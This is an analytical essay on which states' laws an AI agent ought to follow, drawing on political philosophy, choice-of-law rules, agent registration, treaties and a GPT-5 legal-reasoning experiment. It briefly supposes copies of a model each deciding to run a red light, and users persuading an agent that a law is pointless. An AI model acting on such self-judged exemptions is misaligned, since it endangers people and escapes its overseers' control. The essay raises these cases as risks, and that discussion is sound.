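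The remaining condition is monitoring. The preamble to the regulation, as reproduced in the DPO Centre's *Recital 24*, refers to whether people "are tracked on the internet", including possible later profiling to analyse or predict their behaviour. An agent that follows one man's posts for six months fits this description closely. The Upper Tribunal's ruling supports the same conclusion, since it doesn't require a human to do the watching, but it doesn't bind German courts and the Court of Appeal may overturn it. The conclusion probably doesn't depend on that ruling, because Clearview's barrister argued that the rule was meant for those who focus on people in the Union, and the Texan firm does so.

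The GDPR therefore very likely applies to the firm. It may also apply to the developer, because it covers processors outside the Union whose work relates to monitoring people inside it. The AI Act probably doesn't apply to the firm's use of the agent if the managers read the reports only in Texas, because that depends on where the output is used rather than where the monitored people are.

The GDPR allows some tracking of this kind, but the firm would need a lawful basis, most plausibly a legitimate interest that outweighs the former employee's interests. It would also normally have to tell him about the file within a month. Checking whether he is publishing trade secrets might qualify as a legitimate interest if the agent saved only the relevant posts. Saving everything he writes for six months without telling him would be very hard to justify, and stricter rules may apply if his posts reveal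 his health or religion.

On this view, the agent should refuse the job as the firm has described it, even if Texas law allows it, but could offer a narrower search that the firm discloses to the man in Germany. The agent has a moral reason to refuse as well as a legal one, because the firm picked out this particular man and would be ignoring a law meant to protect him.

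## The view that laws bind one at a time, whoever made them

A country that requires a wife to have her husband's permission to travel may also have a sensible traffic code. An agent could have good reason to follow the traffic code and none to help enforce the permission rule. Some philosophers argue that no state's laws bind anyone as a set, and that a particular law binds a particular person only if she has a reason to follow it. If they are right, the agent in the monitoring case does not need a home state.

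### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known version of this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out in detail. On his account, a government has authority over someone if she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by deciding for herself. The directives should rest on reasons that already apply to her, as when a tax law settles how much each person should give towards the common good. Once she accepts a directive, it replaces her own weighing of those reasons, because otherwise she would still be relying on her own judgement. Raz makes an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. For example, a man should choose his own friends even if government psychologists might choose better ones for him.

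A government can therefore have authority over one person but not her neighbour, or on one matter but not another. Raz (1985), in *The Obligation to Obey*, gives the example of someone who uses tools at work that could injure passers-by. The government's experts know more about the danger than he does, so he should follow their safety regulations. Raz also describes a beauty spot where visitors have held so many barbecues that one person's restraint would achieve nothing. If the government bans barbecues and the ban might reverse the trend, each visitor has a new reason to stop.

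Raz also describes an opponent of nuclear power who could block the roads to a construction site. If the opponent thinks the government is reasonably just, he shouldn't block them, because a successful blockade would encourage others to use the same methods and make it harder to govern. This reason applies whether or not the government has authority over him, and Raz points out that a foreign state might hold back for the same reason. An AI agent could be in the foreign state's position towards most governments. Its reason for holding back would then be close to the outsider's duty that Waldron derives from justice.

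None of these examples supports a duty to obey every law. The greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals has no reason to defer to the government about the safety of drugs. Many breaches, such as those nobody discovers, do nothing to weaken a government. Some of the most important laws add nothing to what people already owe one another. Raz writes that he would feel insulted if someone suggested that he refrains from murder because of a duty to obey the law.

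John Finnis, another legal philosopher, objected that the law is a "seamless web" whose subjects may not choose which parts to obey. Raz agrees that states present their law this way, but says it doesn't follow that people must accept it on those terms. To assume that they must is to presuppose the duty Finnis needs to prove.

### Reasons without a general duty

Simmons reaches a similar conclusion by elimination. He rejects consent, fair play, membership and natural duty as general grounds for obedience, and concludes that most people have no political obligation to any existing state, a position called philosophical anarchism. He thinks people should drop the presumption in favour of obedience and decide case by case, but unlike some anarchists, he does not want to abolish the state. He accepts that it is wrong to undermine the useful work of a decent state. He also accepts that a state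 could be legitimate, for example a free and just democracy whose members had really agreed to it.

Simmons still thinks people have strong reasons to follow many laws. Senor explains that some of these reasons concern other people's expectations, since breaking a law may upset plans that others made assuming it would be followed. Senor thinks this is much too weak to replace political obligation. Upsetting people's plans doesn't always wrong them. For example, Edmund Gettier upset many philosophers' plans in the early 1960s with a short paper that refuted the standard definition of knowledge, but he wronged none of them.

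The example shows that upsetting people's plans isn't always wrong. But a driver who crosses to the wrong side of the road also upsets people's plans, and he may kill someone. How much an expectation matters depends on what people stand to lose if it isn't met. Simmons can accept that some laws matter much more than others, since he isn't trying to show that they all bind equally.

Simmons thinks that combining several principles, as Klosko does, produces little more than a list of reasons that sometimes apply, and anarchists never denied that such reasons exist. But a good list might be enough for an agent's designer. Flanigan (2020), in *Do We Have Reasons to Obey the Law?*, recommends asking the easier question of whether we have reasons to obey the law before asking whether we have an obligation to.

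### What happens to the particularity problem

On this view, one has to explain why a particular law gives a particular actor a reason to obey it in a given situation. The explanation may concern traffic, danger or someone's privacy, and it doesn't require a special bond between a person and one state.

Several states' laws can therefore bind the same actor at once. Simmons points out that the ordinary idea of political obligation is hard to apply even to dual citizens, because nobody can honestly promise to defend two countries against all enemies. He suspects that if every citizen owed her state political obligation, dual citizenship would be morally untenable. If laws bind one at a time, a dual citizen has two sets of laws to consider, and an agent working in fifty countries has fifty.

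Laws can still conflict, as when a Texas court orders the firm to disclose its file and German law forbids the disclosure. The agent would then compare what the order and the prohibition each protect, which may be hard but doesn't require anyone to rank Texas and Germany. For instance, the court might need one post as evidence of theft, while the rest of the file concerns the former employee's family.

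In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz responds to critics who say his account leaves out a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, which they think legitimate political authority requires. His earlier article allows for one such bond, in which people who identify with their community may come to owe its laws a kind of loyalty, as friends come to owe loyalty to each other, although nobody has a duty to feel this way. The critics' complaint has less force for an AI agent, which has no such bond with any government.

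Another objection is that Raz's test gives authority to the wrong people. Thomas Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run one of their chemical weapons factories because he will run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. By following Nazi orders, George slows production and so acts better on his own reasons. But it seems perverse to conclude that the Nazis have authority over him. Raz's test probably needs a further condition about justice.

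The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that such a regime might still have authority in some areas, such as traffic. This would help a developer whose agents work under many governments. An agent could follow a dictatorship's traffic rules without the developer first deciding whether the government was just enough to deserve obedience. A natural duty to support just institutions would require that decision.

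### Markie's weaker duty and Steinhoff's reply

In 2009 the philosopher P. J. Markie defended a natural duty that is weaker than Rawls's. Steinhoff (2014), in *Political Obligation and the Particularity Problem*, quotes the argument at length and criticises it. Markie starts from everyone's duty to do what is just and to promote justice. If a woman's reasonably just government has a just law that requires her to do something, she acts justly or promotes justice by doing it. The law's requirement therefore gives her a moral duty to do it, though other considerations may outweigh that duty. Unjust laws create no such duty, even if a reasonably just government made them.

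Markie thinks this avoids the particularity problem because foreign laws don't bind her in the same way. Suppose the American government declared that every French citizen in France must pay it $1,000 a year. Markie argues that the French would have no legal obligation to pay, because the American law isn't a valid rule of a legal system that exists in their society. The tax would also be unjust.

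Steinhoff replies that states can and do impose legal duties on foreigners, most obviously tourists and foreign residents. He also appeals to universal jurisdiction, by which he means laws that forbid everyone to do certain things, whatever their nationality and wherever they are. (Lawyers more often use the term for a court's power to try crimes such as torture that have no connection with the court's own country.) If France has a just law forbidding everyone to do certain things to innocent people, Steinhoff sees no reason why a Canadian in Canada shouldn't have a moral duty to follow it. The tax example shows only that some laws can't justly apply to foreigners, which doesn't help Markie because governments also impose unjust laws on their own citizens.

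So Markie's argument fails to tie anyone to one state. Steinhoff thinks this is harmless because the duty is so weak. People should follow a just instruction addressed to them, whoever gives it, and this isn't strange in the way that owing general obedience to foreign governments would be. Steinhoff imagines a mother who is first to reach a road accident and tells one bystander to call an ambulance and another to put up warning signs. They should do as she asks, although she isn't their mother. Markie thus "dissolves" the particularity problem rather than solving it. Steinhoff adds that the duty has little to do with political obligation as philosophers usually understand it, and that even an anarchist might accept it.

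This is a serious criticism of Markie's article, but it doesn't matter to an engineer, who wants to know which laws an agent should follow, whatever philosophers call the duty. The problem for the engineer is that Markie's duty depends on whether a law is just, and an agent can't always tell. Raz's approach is more practical here because it is based on what following the law would achieve.

### Fraud, the road and the licence fee

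Suppose an agent sells furniture online for a shop in Osaka and drives the shop's delivery van. Japan bans fraud and requires vehicles to keep to the left. Another country, where neither the agent nor the shop has any dealings, passes a statute charging every AI agent in the world an annual licence fee.

The agent should refuse to defraud a customer even if it doesn't yet know whose law applies. Tricking someone out of her money harms her wherever she lives, and it would still be wrong if her country repealed its ban on fraud. The law matters more in borderline cases. Honest sellers disagree about which small defects they have to mention, but buyers may rely on the local rule, so the law gives the agent a new reason to disclose what the rule requires.

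The agent must keep its van on the left in Osaka because the other drivers keep left, not because driving on the right is wrong in itself. Raz would say that the reason is the practice more than the statute. If Japan changed the rule overnight and every driver ignored the change, the van should stay on the left.

Speed limits also depend on expert judgement about what is safe, so an agent with better sensors and faster reactions than any human driver might claim the same exemption as Raz's expert on pharmaceuticals. This is an uncomfortable consequence of the account, because the most capable agents would have the least reason to defer to the government's expertise. They would still have other reasons to keep to the limit. For example, a pedestrian deciding whether to cross relies on how fast vehicles normally travel, and she can't see how good the van's sensors are.

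The licence fee gives the agent no reason to act. It protects nobody from the agent and pays for nothing the shop uses, and leaving it unpaid won't stop a government on the other side of the world from doing its job. But if the shop began selling furniture there, and the fee paid for inspectors who dealt with complaints about AI sellers, the shop would have a good reason to pay.

### Who does the judging

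The main weakness of this view is that the agent must judge each law itself. It may misunderstand what a law is for, or a user may persuade it that an inconvenient law is pointless. Raz accepts that people make mistakes and that temptation and bias distort their judgement. But lawmakers make mistakes too, and people have often done wrong by submitting to authority out of a misguided sense of duty. He thinks whether to defer depends on the subject and the person.

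An AI agent makes the problem worse because it has so many copies. Simmons rejects the argument that people must obey because widespread disobedience would be disastrous. He points out that it would be bad for society if everyone ate lunch at noon, but it isn't wrong for one person to do so. Copies of the same model, however, are likely to reach the same conclusion in the same situation. If one of them decides that it may ignore a red light on an empty road, thousands of others probably will too, so a breach that would be harmless from one person could be dangerous from a widely used model.

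Designers could reduce this burden by sorting laws beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) explains that people who reject a general duty to obey needn't "pick and choose" among all laws. They can accept an obligation to obey in some areas and judge laws on their merits in others. A developer could likewise have its agents follow the traffic rules wherever the vehicle is and the privacy law of anyone they monitor, but disregard fees charged by countries with which they and their principals have no dealings. The agent would then have to recognise what kind of law it faced, which is easier than deciding whether the law is good. For rules that occasionally give bad results, Raz similarly advises departing from them only in clear cases and not reconsidering them in every doubtful one.

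Sorting laws makes an agent more predictable, but it leaves the developer to judge them, so a company in California would decide which German laws deserve compliance. O'Keefe and colleagues' democratic argument for law-following agents is weaker if the developer can exclude laws it considers pointless. Sorting laws by their purpose and publishing the categories would leave less room for the company's preferences. The agent would still encounter laws that fit none of the categories, and it would have to judge those itself or ask a person.

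### The monitoring case, law by law

The tracking affects nobody in Singapore, so Singapore's privacy law gives the agent no reason to refuse the job or accept it. Texas law gives the agent a reason to refuse if, for example, it forbids the tracking in order to protect people from harassment.

German and European privacy law matters most. Even without a statute, the former employee would have an interest in the firm not secretly keeping a file on him. But that interest doesn't settle how long the firm may watch him, what it may save or when it must tell him. Reasonable people disagree about these questions, and an agent working for the firm is badly placed to decide them fairly. Legislators with no stake in this dispute set the GDPR's limits, and the man may have relied on those limits when he decided what to post. The agent will probably treat him better by following them than by setting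 its own.

So the agent should refuse the job as described, as it should if it had to respect the law of the people it affects. But on this view it owes nothing to German law as a whole, and it needs a separate reason to follow each further German law that might apply. If Germany and the European Union repealed their privacy laws, the man would still have an interest in not being watched, so the agent would still have a reason to refuse six months of secret surveillance.

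## Proposals to settle by rule which laws an agent follows

These proposals hold that deciding whose laws an agent follows requires a public rule but not a theory of political obligation. Legislators can require an agent to follow German privacy law even if philosophers never agree on why it should. Similarly, countries chose which side of the road to drive on without settling what makes traffic law binding, and judges have long applied foreign law to cross-border disputes while scholars argued about why.

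Such a rule would be useful even if it weren't the best possible one. The former employee in Germany could find out which law protects him, the firm in Texas could find out what it may ask for, and the developer could test whether its agents comply. If the agent instead judged each law on its merits, none of them would know which laws the agent would follow until it acted.

The proposal for law-following AI depends on a rule for choosing which country's laws an agent follows. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives reasons to prefer law to moral principles as a guide for agents. Law comes from a small set of authoritative sources, and it has established ways of resolving disputes about its meaning. But an agent gets these advantages only once someone has decided which country's sources and courts it should use. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that choice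 out of their research questions. They worry that a single judge could change how every agent reads the law, and they suggest a panel of judges chosen at random from around the United States.

Kolt and colleagues leave open who makes the rule, which matters because each legislature can make a different one. Suppose Germany required agents to follow the law of the people they affect, and Texas required them to follow the law of their users. The agent in the monitoring case would then have two rules and no way to choose between them. A public rule therefore solves the problem only if states agree on it, or if one state can impose it on everyone who builds agents.

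### Choice of law

Under choice-of-law rules, which lawyers also call the conflict of laws or private international law, a court in Berlin may decide a case under French law. *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* notes that these rules are usually domestic or regional, so two courts may choose different laws for the same dispute.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, sets the general rule in most of the European Union for wrongs that don't arise from a contract. Under Article 4, a court starts with the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the person responsible acted or where indirect consequences follow. If both parties habitually live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court may depart from both rules if the wrong is manifestly more closely connected with another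 country.

Suppose an agent running in Singapore for the Texan firm wipes a computer in a Munich factory, and the factory's Austrian customers then lose money. Under the preamble to Rome II, damage to property occurs in the country where the property was damaged. German law therefore governs the factory's claim, even though the server is in Singapore and the customers' losses are in Austria. If the computer belonged to another Texan company, Texas law would normally apply instead.

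The monitoring case probably falls outside this rule, because Rome II excludes claims for violations of privacy. A German court would use an older German rule, which applies the law of the place where the defendant acted unless the injured person chooses the law of the place where the injury occurred. The former employee could choose German law. If he didn't, the court would have to decide whether the firm had acted in Texas, where its managers gave the instruction, or in Singapore, where the agent carried it out.

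Many American states, including Texas, use a more flexible test from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, which the American Law Institute published in 1971. A court applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the events and the parties. In a tort case, it considers where the injury and the conduct took place, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them was centred. It also considers the purpose of each state's law, rather than simply counting these connections.

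*Babcock v. Jackson*, which New York's highest court decided in 1963, shows the reasoning behind the test. A New York driver took a friend to Ontario for the weekend and crashed there. Ontario law barred passengers from suing their drivers, mainly to stop the two from colluding against insurers. The court applied New York law because everyone involved lived in New York and Ontario had little interest in protecting a New York insurer. Rome II would usually give the same result, but through a fixed exception for cases where both parties live in the same country.

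The result of the American test is hard to predict in the former employee's case. The firm and its managers are in Texas, and he is in Germany. If he worked for the firm in Houston and moved abroad afterwards, their relationship was also centred in Texas. A Texan judge could reasonably choose Texan or German law.

The parties to a contract can reduce this uncertainty by naming the law that governs it. *Law at the Speed of AI* would extend this to agents by attaching machine-readable contracts to each registered agent. The contracts would record the parties' choice of law, and software would check each act against them before the agent performed it. This could work well between the firm and the developer, but their agreement on Californian law can't remove the rights of the former employee, who has signed nothing. Even consumers who do sign generally keep, under EU rules, their mandatory rights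 under the law of their home country.

### The missing forum

A court has an advantage over an agent because it already belongs to a legal system. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, describe how a court first decides whether it has authority to hear a case, and then decides which country's law applies. For the second step it uses the choice-of-law rules of the forum, the legal system in which it sits, so a judge in Houston uses the Texas rules.

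An agent has no forum, so if engineers tell it to use choice-of-law rules to find out which country's law to follow, it first needs to know which country's choice-of-law rules to use.

The rules on which court may hear a case don't fill the gap. Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, explains that French and Italian courts use the same EU regulation to decide whether they have jurisdiction, but only in EU cases. When the defendant is outside the Union, like the Texan firm, courts generally apply national rules. More than one court might then accept the former employee's claim.

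O'Keefe and colleagues' suggestion that an agent predict how a court would rule has the same problem. They compare it to an "Erie guess", in which an American federal court predicts how a state's highest court would decide an unsettled question of state law. But the federal court already knows which state's law to predict, because *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941) requires it to use the choice-of-law rules of the state where it sits.

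A designer could give the agent an imaginary forum, such as the court where the affected person would most likely sue, and have it follow that court's rules on which law applies. For the former employee, this is probably a German court. But claimants can often choose the court that suits them from several, so the agent would have to guess their choice. The designer could instead use the courts of the developer's home state. Californian rules would then determine which law applies to this agent, and French rules which law applies to a competitor's agent, even if both were following the same man.

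States could also agree on choice-of-law rules written for agents. The natural place to draft them is the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation that prepares treaties on such questions. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026), by the HCCH's secretariat, lists unsettled questions about automated contracts, including how to locate the parties and what should connect a contract to a country if the contract names no law or court. It also discusses decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on shared code and may have no head office. Proposals for deciding which law governs these organisations would use the location of the core developers, a choice-of-law clause in the code, or the place most closely connected with the organisation's activities. Each could be adapted to AI agents. But the secretariat proposed only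 to keep monitoring the subject and report again in 2027.

Even with agreed rules, an agent would have a harder job than a court because it has to decide which law applies before it acts. A judge applying Rome II knows where the damage occurred, but an agent about to delete a file may not know who depends on it or where they live.

### Criminal and regulatory laws that apply together

Choice of law mostly concerns claims between private parties, such as a claim for compensation. The court picks one law for each issue. Criminal and regulatory laws work differently. A German prosecutor applies German criminal law and doesn't consider whether Texan law would be more suitable. If both states' criminal laws cover an act, a single act can break both.

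These laws accumulate by subject as well as by country. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a legal guide, points out that a single use of an agent can involve data protection, financial regulation, consumer protection, competition and cybersecurity law. Five such subjects in four places could subject an agent to twenty sets of rules, and choice of law removes none of them. For example, the GDPR's own provisions on monitoring people in the Union make it apply to the firm, whichever law governs a claim for damages.

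Regulation also affects private claims. Rome II allows a court to apply certain overriding rules of its own country even when foreign law governs the rest of the case. According to a summary in *1st issue of journal of private international law for 2026* (2026), Felix Berner argues that state interests have become much more powerful in recent years and put pressure on traditional choice-of-law rules. Cappiello (2026), in *Converging substantive and choice-of-law rules in AI-related harm*, warns that the EU's new rules on AI don't fit well with its rules on applicable law, which could lead to uneven enforcement. An agent that used choice-of-law rules to select one country's law and ignored the rest would miss many laws that its developer and user could be punished for breaking.

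### Registration and ships' flags

A rule could instead give each agent a home state, whose law it would follow wherever it worked. Ships already have one. A ship may have a Greek owner and a Filipino crew, and it spends much of its time outside any state's territory. According to Legal Service India, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a ship the nationality of the state where it is registered, and requires a genuine link between them. On the high seas, normally only that state has jurisdiction over the ship.

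Several writers want to register AI agents, mainly so that people can identify who is responsible for them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that firms must register with a state before they can sue or be sued in its courts, and that agents have no comparable system. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) predicts that billions of agents will merge, split and dissolve, so nobody will know which one caused an accident. It compares this to the problem sprawling businesses posed before the law recognised corporations.

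The proposals differ in what registration would involve. *How to Count AIs* (2026) would have existing company registries create "A-corps", which would publicly tie an agent's actions to known humans. Countries could recognise each other's A-corps if they met minimum standards, as they already recognise foreign companies. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes several levels of registration. According to the summary in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the lowest level would give the agent an identifier, the next would record details such as its deployer and permissions, and the highest would also require a bond to pay for harm. The European Union already has a database of a narrow group of high-risk AI systems, but registration there does not directly limit what a running system does.

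Registration helps most when there is nobody else to hold responsible. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) describes an article that draws on the rules for ships, aircraft, drones and driverless cars. The article tests five legal doctrines that could make someone pay for harm an agent causes, including negligence and product liability, and finds that all of them fail at some point if the agent has no identifiable developer or deployer. Legal personhood alone wouldn't help, because the agent would have no representative, assets or shutdown mechanism.

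But identifying an agent doesn't settle which law governs its work. If owners can choose where to register, they may choose the state with the weakest rules. The Gipster (2026), a blog, describes how American shipowners turned to Panama's register in the 1920s to avoid Prohibition and neutrality laws, and how a former US secretary of state set up Liberia's in 1948. Sailors call these flags of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register over 40 per cent of the world's merchant shipping by capacity, although most of the owners are based elsewhere.

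The requirement of a genuine link hasn't prevented this, partly because the convention doesn't define the term. In the *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case of 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the requirement exists to help flag states carry out their duties, and that other states can't use it to challenge the validity of a registration. A rule requiring agents to have a genuine link with their home state would have to define that link much more strictly.

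An agent would also be far easier to move than a ship. Shawn Bayern showed in 2014 that anyone can give an algorithm legal personality by putting it in control of a limited liability company. Building on this, LoPucki (2021) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that such companies can easily move to another legal system and that governments compete to register them, which makes it almost impossible for any one government to regulate them. Governments could come to compete for agents in the same way.

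Legislators could stop owners from choosing whichever register suits them by requiring each developer to use the one in its own country. But a survey of AI agents described on Lawfare found that 67 per cent of their developers were in the United States and 12 per cent in China. Most agents would then follow American law, even when they worked for a Nigerian user on a matter that affected only Nigerians.

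The comparison with ships supports a more limited rule. A flag state's jurisdiction is exclusive only on the high seas. When a Liberian tanker enters Hamburg, it has to follow the port's rules, and German inspectors can detain it if it is unsafe. An agent rarely works anywhere like the high seas, because almost everything it does affects a person, an account or a machine in some state's territory. The law of the state where it is registered could sensibly govern its internal affairs, as a corporation's home law does, but there is little reason for that law to override the law of the places where its actions have effects.

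### Obeying every law that may apply

A cautious developer could have the agent obey the laws of every state instead of choosing between them. This rule needs no forum, and no one could use a flag of convenience to get around it. It would also protect the former employee, since the agent would follow German law.

The share of acts that every state permits falls quickly as the number of states rises. Suppose each of 190 states bans 2 per cent of the things an agent might do, and that the bans are independent, so one state's bans are no guide to another's. One state then permits 98 per cent of acts. Two states both permit 0.98 × 0.98 of them, or about 96 per cent. All 190 permit 0.98 to the power of 190, or about 2 per cent, so an agent that obeyed every state's laws would have to refuse nearly everything.

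Real laws overlap, so the loss would be smaller. Nearly every state bans theft, and an agent loses nothing more when the 190th state bans it too. In the table, each state still bans about 2 per cent of acts, but all 190 states share some of those bans, and the rest are independent.

| Share of each state's bans that all states have in common | Acts that all 190 states permit |
|---|---|
| None | About 2% |
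| Half | About 15% |
| Nine-tenths | About 67% |
| All | 98% |

Even if states agreed on nine-tenths of what they banned, their remaining differences would rule out nearly a third of what an agent might do. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody can count the acts open to an agent, and real disagreements cluster by region, religion and type of government. But small differences between many states can still add up to a large restriction.

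Unusual laws cause the trouble. India makes it an offence to publish a map that shows its borders differently from the official version, and Pakistan has a similar law. An agent that obeyed both could not publish an ordinary map of Kashmir for anyone, including a schoolteacher in Peru. If agents obeyed every country's laws everywhere, each legislature could restrict what they do for people in other countries, who cannot vote in its elections.

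A narrower version of the rule counts only the states connected with the task. With the same 2 per cent and no overlap, an agent obeying four states could still do about 92 per cent of what it otherwise could, which helps explain why obeying all four seems reasonable in the monitoring case. With fifty states, the figure falls to about 36 per cent. The former employee's posts could attract replies from that many countries, so someone would have to decide which connections count, which the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

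Obeying the strictest law anywhere makes more sense for a few acts that could cause grave and permanent harm than for most of what agents do. If a user asks for help making a pathogen more contagious, an agent that follows the strictest country's rule gives up little of value.

### Laws that nearly all states share

The opposite approach is to have the agent follow only the laws that nearly all states share. It would refuse to commit murder, theft, fraud or extortion wherever it was working, and no single government could add to the list. It wouldn't need to know where its user or its server was.

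Someone would still have to compile the list. If it included everything that most countries treat as a crime, it would include defamation, although many lawyers regard criminal defamation laws as a threat to free speech. Counting national laws is also difficult because states may use the same word for different offences. Treaties have the advantage that governments have already agreed on a text, and anyone can look up which states have accepted it. More than 190 parties have joined the United Nations Convention against Corruption, which requires them to make bribing their officials a crime.

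Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, propose agents that follow their principal's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Before acting, the agent would look for parts of its plan that the treaty might forbid, work out plausible interpretations of the relevant provisions and, if necessary, consult other international law or a tribunal's rulings. It would then estimate the chance of a breach and refuse if it was above an acceptable level. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the language model doing this reasoning is probabilistic, so the proposal depends on how reliably the model can check its own plans.

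Maas and Olasunkanmi think treaties could provide a minimum standard for agents in different countries, because states have consented to them. They also suggest that a common treaty might reduce the risk that an agent working across borders faces conflicting national laws. A treaty could set up its own tribunal to settle disputes about its meaning, which would give agents the common forum they lack under choice of law.

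The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, such as in their armed forces or ministries. Maas and Olasunkanmi deliberately leave private users aside, so the proposal would not cover the Texan firm's agent. They mention that a treaty might cover every agent operating from a participating state's territory, but the states that joined would then have to agree on where an agent operates.

Existing treaties would also give a private agent very little to follow, since an agent can't carry out a state's duty to pass legislation. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no duties specific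 to general-purpose AI by doing so. *Governance by Design* (2026) adds that the convention creates obligations for states, not for agents, platforms or protocols.

The monitoring case shows how much a shared core leaves out. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Germany and the United States have joined it, but Singapore has not. The covenant also doesn't settle whether a firm may save a former employee's public posts for six months. An agent that followed only the shared core would refuse to blackmail the man but could keep tracking him. The core is more useful as a minimum that an agent observes before it works out whose other laws apply.

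### When one state orders what another forbids

The hardest test for these four rules is a case in which an agent can't obey one state without disobeying another. European companies faced something close to this over American sanctions on Iran. The EU's blocking statute, a regulation from 1996, forbids them to comply with certain American sanctions laws. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions, which threatened foreign companies with penalties for dealing with certain Iranian banks. The EU added these sanctions to the laws covered by the statute.

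Telekom Deutschland provided telephone and internet services to the Hamburg branch of Bank Melli Iran. Telekom Deutschland's parent company, Deutsche Telekom, earned about half of its revenue in the United States. In November 2018, shortly after the American sanctions on the bank took effect, Telekom Deutschland ended the contracts, and the bank sued in Hamburg.

In *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that the blocking statute applied even though no American authority had ordered Telekom to do anything. A company may normally end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it was complying with the sanctions, the company has to prove that it wasn't. If it can't, a national court can cancel the termination, unless the company's likely losses would make that disproportionate. One relevant factor is whether the company asked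 the European Commission for permission to comply, as the statute allows.

Telekom faced the threat of American penalties, not a direct American order. The conflict is sharper for a German subsidiary of an American company, because the American rules on Iran also bind foreign companies that Americans own or control. (The EU restored many of its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, so the same contract would raise different questions today.) Suppose such a subsidiary had used an agent to manage its contracts in 2018, and the agent found that the bank was on the American list.

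If an agent used choice-of-law rules, its answer would depend on which court or agency it imagined deciding the matter. A German court would apply the blocking statute whatever law the contract named. The US Treasury, which enforces the sanctions, would apply American law without using choice-of-law rules.

Registration would give a clear but arbitrary answer. An agent registered in Delaware would end the contract, while one registered in Ireland would keep it. The subsidiary could get the result it wanted by choosing its agent, and neither government would accept the software's registration elsewhere as an excuse.

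If the agent had to obey every law, it would have no permissible option. If it had to obey only the core of laws that states share, it could either comply with the American sanctions or not, since most states had neither adopted them nor forbidden companies to comply with them. The decision would go back to the subsidiary's managers, who would face the same conflict.

### Whether refusing to act is a way out

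Refusing works when both conflicting laws are prohibitions. An agent that can't draw Kashmir in a way that satisfies both India and Pakistan can leave the map out. But when a law requires someone to act, doing nothing can break it. If the agent left the bank's contract alone, the bank would keep its telephone lines and the subsidiary would violate the American sanctions. If the agent let the contract expire because of the sanctions, the subsidiary could violate the blocking statute, which forbids complying with them "actively or by deliberate omission".

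The agent can still leave the decision to the subsidiary's lawyers. It could keep the contract in place, explain the conflict to them and wait for instructions. The lawyers could ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions, or ask the US Treasury for a licence to keep serving the bank. Deferring to the lawyers is probably the best an agent can do, provided there is enough time and the delay does little harm.

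Courts can sometimes resolve such conflicts too, as when a Texas court orders the firm to disclose its file and German law forbids it. The US Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that a foreign ban on disclosure doesn't prevent an American court from ordering it, but that courts should take the foreign state's interests into account. In *Volkswagen v. Valdez* (1995), a lawsuit over a car accident, a trial court ordered Volkswagen to produce its company telephone book, which would have violated German privacy law. The Texas Supreme Court took Germany's interests into account and ruled for Volkswagen, partly because the plaintiffs could get the information in other ways.

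If the agent immediately deleted the file or sent it to the other side, the judge would lose the chance to weigh these interests. It should preserve the file, alert the firm's lawyers and wait for a ruling. But the file would not exist if the agent had refused the tracking job at the start, when no law required it to do anything.

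## Whether AI systems can work out which law applies

Whichever laws an agent is supposed to follow, it has to be able to identify them. An agent that follows the law of the people it affects has to know where they live, and one that follows its user's law has to know where the user is and what that state forbids. Recent models apply a choice-of-law rule almost perfectly when given the facts. They do much worse when nobody mentions a country, and they often break rules they have just read.

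### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 American federal judges. In the case, Beatrice Parker is badly injured in a car driven by her friend, Gary Rodgers. A court has valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would allow her the full amount, but Kansas law, as the case documents present it, caps such damages at $250,000. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

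Klerman and Spamann varied three features of the case:

- **The court.** It sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts, like those in Texas, use the "most significant relationship" test, which the experimenters took to favour the state where both friends lived at the time.
- **The accident.** It happened in Kansas while both friends lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. The two courts should therefore always reach opposite answers.
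- **Sympathy.** Either Parker or Rodgers was the more appealing character, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

This made eight versions. Each judge had 50 minutes to read the findings of fact, a memorandum from each side and the legal sources, and then decide.

Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same documents and ran each version 25 times, for 200 runs in total. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state every time, while only 52 per cent of the judges did. Ten of the 13 judges given the Wyoming version followed the law, compared with 22 of the 48 given the South Dakota version. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or on GPT-5. The model couldn't identify the study the documents came from, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

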